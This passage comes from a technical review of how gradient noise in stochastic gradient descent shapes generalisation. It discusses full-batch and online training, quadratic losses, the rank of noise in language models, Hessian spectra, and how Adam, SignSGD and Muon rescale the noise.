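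The experiment shows that noise is not necessary for generalisation, but it doesn't rule out an effect in ordinary training. Geiping and colleagues describe gradient noise as an intermediate factor whose benefits one can get by other means. Their network and most of the usual settings came from years of work with SGD, which if anything put full-batch training at a disadvantage. Their method takes much more computation, since full-batch descent makes one update per pass through CIFAR-10, while SGD with batches of 100 makes 500.

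### When examples do not repeat

Vyas and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, tested whether small batches help when training never uses an example twice, which they call online learning. They trained networks on image and language data and found no generalisation benefit from small batches in this setting. For the same number of steps, larger batches gave less noisy updates and did at least as well, and the only advantage of small batches was that they used less computation.

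They suggest that online SGD follows roughly the same path as noiseless gradient descent, with random deviations around it. To test this, they reduced the noise partway through training, and the loss quickly dropped to about the level of a run with little noise from the start. The noisy run did not end up ahead, as it should have if the noise had led training to a better region.

Noise should help generalisation less when every example is new. The average batch gradient is then the gradient of the expected test loss, so training lowers that loss directly, and there is no fixed training set to memorise. Noise could still help by leading the weights to a better valley, but Vyas and colleagues saw no sign of this.

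### Quadratic losses, where noise only hurts

In *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?*, Paquette, Adlam and Paquette (2022) proved that the noise in SGD worsens generalisation on convex quadratic problems with many dimensions, even when SGD passes through the same data many times. They also derived exact formulas for the training and test loss over time.

In linear regression, the gradient is a linear function of the weights, so with independently drawn batches, SGD's average weights after any number of steps equal those of gradient descent. The noise only spreads the weights around that average. Because the test loss is quadratic, this spread raises the average test loss by half the trace of the product of the test Hessian and the weight covariance. This amount is never negative, so noise of any shape or rank cannot bring the average test loss below that of gradient descent.

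SGD is still useful in such problems because it is efficient, which Paquette and colleagues attribute to what they call implicit conditioning. In the earlier example, with a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0.1 in 999 others, full-batch descent needs a learning rate below 0.02 to stay stable. With 1,000 training examples, SGD with a batch size of one can take 1,000 steps at a rate of 0.005 for the same computation as one full-batch step. The learning rates of those steps add up to 5, at least 250 times the full-batch figure, so SGD gets much further along the shallow directions.

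The theorem of Wu and colleagues also concerns linear regression. It gives the same upper bound on the test loss for small-batch SGD and for large-batch SGD with random multipliers. This supports their claim that the noise's distribution matters little once its covariance is fixed, but neither kind of noise helps in this model.

### Why the results differ

HaoChen and colleagues note that the effect they prove would not appear in linear regression. There, the curvature and the gradient noise caused by a given amount of label noise are the same everywhere, so the noise doesn't bias SGD towards any particular perfect fit. In their own model and in neural networks, both the curvature and the gradient noise differ between perfect fits. Paquette and colleagues' theorem therefore doesn't contradict the results for label noise or rule out a benefit in deep networks.

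Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how often the experiments repeat their data. Those that favour anisotropic noise used small training sets or many passes. On the schedule Wu and colleagues describe, a run with batches of 5,000 goes through CIFAR-100 at least 6,000 times. Under such conditions, the network can fit the training set in many ways, which differ in test accuracy. When Vyas and colleagues trained without repeating data, the benefit of small batches disappeared.

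Raising the batch size B without changing the learning rate η lowers η/B, which weakens the penalty on tr Σ. Raising the learning rate can restore this ratio until the steps become unstable. The learning rate also has an effect separate from the noise. Xing and colleagues found that SGD bounces between the walls of a valley well above its floor. Halving the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced this height in VGG-11 from 0.0625 to 0.0102 in the first epoch. It hardly changed the angle between successive gradients, which depended on the batch size.

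They also checked whether single updates crossed barriers in the loss. In VGG-11, none did in the first or tenth epoch, and only 13 of 450 did in the hundredth. This makes it less likely that repeatedly jumping over barriers explains why SGD generalises well, although a path of many small steps could still cross one.

Whether small or large batches do better can depend on how the training budget is set. For the same amount of computation, small batches usually do better because they allow many more updates. For the same number of updates, large batches give more accurate gradients, which helps if the data are new. If the data are repeated, large batches can still generalise worse after the same number of updates, and Geiping and colleagues needed both longer training and an explicit penalty to make them match small batches.

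None of these studies varied only the rank of the noise. Zhu and colleagues came closest by restricting the noise to 20 directions or to one, but only in one small network that started from a poor solution. A cleaner test would train a standard network from the start with noise in only the top C − 1 directions of Σ, and compare the result with training under noise of the same total variance in the remaining directions.

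## Do the findings hold for language models and adaptive optimisers?

The findings only partly apply to language models. A language model usually has more outputs than features, so the number of outputs no longer limits the rank of the noise, even at the last hidden layer. Measurements in transformers, the architecture behind most language models, show uneven spectra but don't give a reliable count of noisy directions. Adam, the standard optimiser for these models, and Muon, a newer alternative, also reshape the noise before it reaches the weights.

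### More outputs than features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. It has one output for every token in its vocabulary. *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the number of outputs usually exceeds 10,000 or even 100,000.

The earlier limit on feature noise relied on the readout W having few rows. Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026), in *Spectral Lens*, trained language models with a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. W has one row per token, and each row has 768 numbers in their smallest models, so the rows can span the whole feature space.

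| Model | Outputs, C | Width, k | Limit on the rank of feature noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 10 | 512 | 9 |
| Language model, 12 layers | 50,304 | 768 | 768 |
| Language model, 48 layers | 50,304 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

The limit now equals the width, so it excludes nothing. Li and Huang's result that the kernel K ends training with rank at most C also excludes nothing, because k features can never give K a rank above k, which is already less than C. For the readout weights, the earlier limit of (C − 1)k excludes only 768 of 38.6 million dimensions.

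The limit of N − 1 noisy directions across all the weights still holds, but N is the number of sequences the text is cut into, because training programs draw whole sequences of tokens. Liu and colleagues used two arrangements. In one, they cut 100 billion tokens into sequences of 1,024, which gives about 98 million examples, enough in principle to make 79 per cent of the directions noisy in a model with 124 million weights. In the other, they cut 10 billion tokens into sequences of 65,536, which gives only about 153,000 examples, enough for at most 0.1 per cent of the directions in a model with 162 million weights.

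### Rare tokens blur the class structure

In the image classifiers, about C − 1 directions stood out because the class-average gradients differed and all classes were about equally common. Token frequencies are much less even. They roughly follow Zipf's law, which says that the j-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/j. In a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, the most common one would make up 8.8 per cent of the text, while the 10,000th would appear once in 114,000 tokens.

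The between-class part of Σ weights each class by its frequency. If the class-average gradients were perpendicular and equally long, the variance along their directions would also fall roughly as 1/j. The top ten directions would account for about a quarter of the between-class variance and the top thousand for about two-thirds, with no clear gap separating the class directions from the rest. Many of the weaker directions could be indistinguishable from the variation within classes.

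Rare tokens contribute little noise in absolute terms but a lot relative to their gradient. In a batch of 500,000 independently drawn tokens, the most common token would appear about 44,000 times, and this count would typically vary by 0.5 per cent between batches. The 10,000th token would appear about four times, and its count would typically vary by nearly 50 per cent.

In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found that gradient descent learns infrequent words more slowly than frequent ones. Adam and methods that use only the sign of each gradient component are less sensitive to word frequency. The same pattern appeared in image networks and linear models when the classes were similarly unbalanced, so it doesn't depend on text or transformers. In a linear model, they showed that the imbalance makes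 the gradients and Hessians uneven across classes and correlated with each other.

### Curvature in language models

*Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Hessian eigenvalues of well-trained language models follow a power law, as they do in convolutional networks. For a given language model, this structure predicted generalisation during training, while the usual measures of sharpness were nearly useless for predicting it. This weakens any argument that noise helps language models by leading them to flat minima.

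Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, point out that this work covered only models with fewer than a billion parameters. For much larger models, they developed a method that estimates the product of H and a vector v by moving the weights slightly forwards and backwards along v and comparing the gradients. In Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights, isolated outliers appeared when the size of this movement was between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 or 0.01, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix, so the lack of a gap between outliers and the rest of the spectrum can be a numerical artefact.

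Granziol and Juarev also estimated the Hessian spectrum of an OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, using ten Lanczos steps. Ten steps give at most ten distinct eigenvalues, too few to test whether the number of outliers matches the vocabulary size. The estimate included very large negative eigenvalues. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so Σ cannot be proportional to the Hessian in this model.

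Measurements of single layers are also hard to combine into a picture of the whole model. Granziol and Juarev multiplied the Hessian of a language model with 0.6 billion parameters by random vectors and split the result by layer. Leaving out the other layers' contributions changed each layer's part of the result by 94 per cent of its length on average. *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, by contrast, predicts that a large C makes the Hessian nearly block-diagonal, so that curvature mostly couples weights within the same block. The language model does not have this structure when each block is a whole layer.

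### Gradient spectra in transformers

Even an exact Hessian spectrum would not determine the shape of the noise. Liu and colleagues measured gradients directly, one for each of 512 held-out sequences. They analysed individual weight matrices, by default one in the last attention block. In the smallest models this matrix has 589,824 weights, but 512 gradients can span at most 512 directions. The concentration of the spectrum varied between model designs and between the matrices they checked.

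*Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations* (2025), an earlier workshop paper by the same team, found that gradient spectra flatten from the output back towards the input. The gradients therefore become more isotropic during backpropagation, as one would expect if each layer's varied inputs and activations spread them over more directions.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, found stronger signs of low rank. They measured how many directions hold 90 per cent of the total in a set of batch gradients for one task. In a transformer with about 500,000 weights, trained on tasks such as copying and sorting digits, the number was between two and eight. They also tested LoRA, which trains small low-rank matrices called adapters while the original weights stay frozen. For LoRA adapters in two versions of GPT-2, the number was between three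 and eight.

In larger models, gradients could appear to have low rank only because so few were sampled. Thirty random vectors of equal length in a space of a billion dimensions are almost perpendicular, so 27 directions hold about 90 per cent of their total squared length, even if the vectors come from a distribution spread equally over all billion dimensions. To test for this effect, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko replaced every gradient with a random vector of the same length and repeated the analysis. In one set of layers of Qwen-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, the real gradients had a clearly lower effective rank than the random vectors. In Qwen-7B, the two effective ranks were practically the same, so the apparent low rank there could be a sampling effect.

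There is a further problem with reading these figures as noise spectra. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko did not subtract the mean gradient, so for batches of B examples their matrix estimates

Σ/B + ggᵀ.

Suppose the total variance tr Σ is 100 times the squared length of the mean gradient g. The mean gradient then accounts for about 1 per cent of the expected squared length of a single-example gradient, but 91 per cent for a batch of 1,000. Increasing the batch size is therefore enough for a single direction to pass the 90 per cent mark, even though the shape of the noise has not changed.

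The leading directions also turned quickly. In the small transformer, the overlap between the leading subspace and its starting position fell from 1 to between 0.12 and 0.17 within 100 steps, as the network relearned a task it had lost by training too long on another. Restricting the updates to the starting subspace left accuracy at 10 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for ordinary training. With LoRA adapters, however, the same restriction gave most of the improvement of ordinary training (0.052 compared with 0.060), even though the subspace contained only 15 per cent of the squared length of the ordinary run's total movement. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko draw no geometric conclusions from the LoRA test, but it makes the evidence against a fixed subspace mixed.

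### A low-rank gradient is not low-rank noise

Some training methods for language models rely on a different kind of low rank, that of each layer's gradient matrix rather than the noise covariance. GaLore (2024) saves memory by projecting this matrix onto a few leading directions, which it recomputes at intervals. This works well if the matrix is close to low-rank. Its rank can be higher or lower than that of the noise covariance.

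As in linear networks, low-rank gradient matrices can still produce high-rank noise, because their rows and columns can differ between batches. Conversely, suppose each batch's gradient for a 768 by 768 weight matrix is a fixed matrix plus or minus the identity matrix. The gradients can then have full rank, 768, but the noise has rank one because it moves the weights only along a single line.

Even after projection, the noise can vary in many directions. If GaLore keeps 128 directions on one side of this matrix, the projected gradient has 128 × 768 = 98,304 independent entries, and the noise can vary in all of them. GaLore's success is therefore not direct evidence of restricted diffusion.

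### Adam rescales the noise weight by weight

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. It then changes the weight by approximately

−η m/√v.

If the noise in a weight's gradient is much larger than the average gradient, √v is close to the standard deviation of that noise. Dividing by √v then gives every such weight a similar amount of noise. If two weights have independent noise with variances of 10,000 and 1, both variances become about 1 before the averaging in m, and the effective rank rises from 1 to 2.

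The invented spectrum used earlier to compare measures of rank had an effective rank of about 40. If each eigenvector lay along a single weight, Adam's rescaling would raise this to about a million. But Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, so it cannot even out differences that come from correlations. If the gradient noise in two weights has equal variance and a correlation of 0.99, its variance is 199 times as large along their sum as along their difference. Adam divides both gradients by the same number, which leaves this ratio unchanged.

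SignSGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient component, is a simpler relative of Adam that one can analyse exactly. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, use a result by Enea Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues for Gaussian noise that is independent between weights. For a weight with average gradient g and single-example noise of standard deviation σ, the sign has

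average: a = erf(√(B/2) g/σ), variance: 1 − a²,

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1 as its argument grows from zero. For g = 1 and σ = 10, the formula gives:

| Batch size | SGD: average gradient | SGD: noise variance | SignSGD: average sign | SignSGD: noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

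Only the ratio g/σ matters for SignSGD. A weight with g = 0.01 and σ = 0.1 would have the same values in the last two columns, although its noise variance under SGD is 10,000 times smaller. When every gradient is small compared with its noise, the variance is close to 1 for all weights, so the noise is nearly isotropic regardless of the diagonal of Σ.

The earlier results on escape and diffusion describe noise with covariance Σ/B. Adam changes the covariance of the noise that reaches the weights, which limits how far those results apply to language models trained with it. Ignashin and colleagues measured the spread of a small language model's weights in 50 runs, but they also used plain SGD, so the levels they found may not hold under Adam.

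### Muon amplifies noise in weak directions

Muon rescales whole gradient matrices instead of single weights, making all the non-zero singular values (the strengths of a matrix's directions) equal. Liu and colleagues use Muon to train the hidden-layer matrices and Adam to train the other parameters.

Suppose the full gradient of a layer is a 2 by 2 diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 0, and a random batch changes the 0 to 0.1 or −0.1. Under SGD, this noise is 1 per cent as large as the useful part of the step. Muon changes the 10 to 1 and the ±0.1 to ±1, so the noise becomes as large as the useful part. But if a batch changes the larger entry from 10 to 8 or 12, Muon still turns it into 1, which removes the noise in that direction.

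In practice, Muon applies this step to a running average of gradients, which lets some of the noise cancel first. Some noise always remains, though, and Muon enlarges it. The usual implementation equalises the strengths only approximately, so extremely weak directions can remain weaker than the others.

Li and Huang's Theorem 25 bounds the rank of feature noise under Muon, but in a language model the directions it allows already fill the feature space, so it excludes nothing. Muon does change the relative strength of the directions, which a bound on rank cannot measure.

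### What batch size reveals about the noise

Srećković and colleagues trained a transformer language model with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens, tuning the learning rate and momentum for both SGD and Adam. SGD with momentum matched Adam at a batch size of 64 sequences but fell far behind at 1,024. This contradicts an older explanation, which held that Adam copes better with heavy-tailed gradient noise. If noise were the main reason for the gap, smaller batches should widen it, because their gradients are noisier.

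SGD also beat Adam in two longer runs with small batches, one training a model with 410 million parameters on batches of eight sequences and the other a model with a billion parameters on batches of 16. In these experiments, Adam's running average of squared gradients covered only about 20 steps, whatever the batch size. With so few sequences per step, that average may have been noisy enough to put Adam at a disadvantage.

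These results show that SGD can tolerate a lot of noise, not that noise helps it. For the same number of tokens, batches of 64 allow about 40,000 steps and batches of 1,024 only about 2,500. SGD's average step does not grow with the batch size, so the main effect of a larger batch is that SGD takes fewer steps. As the table above shows, SignSGD's average step grows roughly as the square root of the batch size until the signs are nearly always right, which partly makes up for the smaller number of steps. When Srećković and colleagues trained for more steps at a large batch size, SGD caught up considerably. This agrees with Vyas and colleagues, who found that small batches do not improve generalisation when training never repeats data.

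Uneven token frequencies do not explain the gap by themselves either. With large batches, SGD did worse than Adam on all tokens, especially rare ones. Its extra difficulty with rare tokens disappeared when the batches were small, even though the token frequencies were the same.

Srećković and colleagues investigated why SGD does worse than Adam with large batches by combining the direction of one optimiser's step with the length of the other's. Adam's direction with SGD's length performed about as well as Adam, while the reverse combination performed about as badly as SGD. Limiting the largest 10 per cent of components in SGD's step also narrowed the gap. The problem therefore seems to be how SGD divides its step among the weights, and it is most severe when there is least noise.

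Batch size affects what a language model learns internally. Liu and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each batch size and compared models at the same loss. The distribution of hidden-activation variance across directions differed much more between batch sizes than between random seeds at the same batch size. Models whose activation variance fell off more slowly in the weaker directions early in training needed fewer tokens to reach the target loss, including in models with up to 3.57 billion parameters.

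The effect was present with Adam and stronger with Muon, as expected if Muon amplifies weak noise. But runs with different batch sizes also differ in learning rate and number of updates, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the noise. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Srećković and colleagues ran a direct test, which would hold batch size, learning rate and number of updates fixed and change only the noise covariance.
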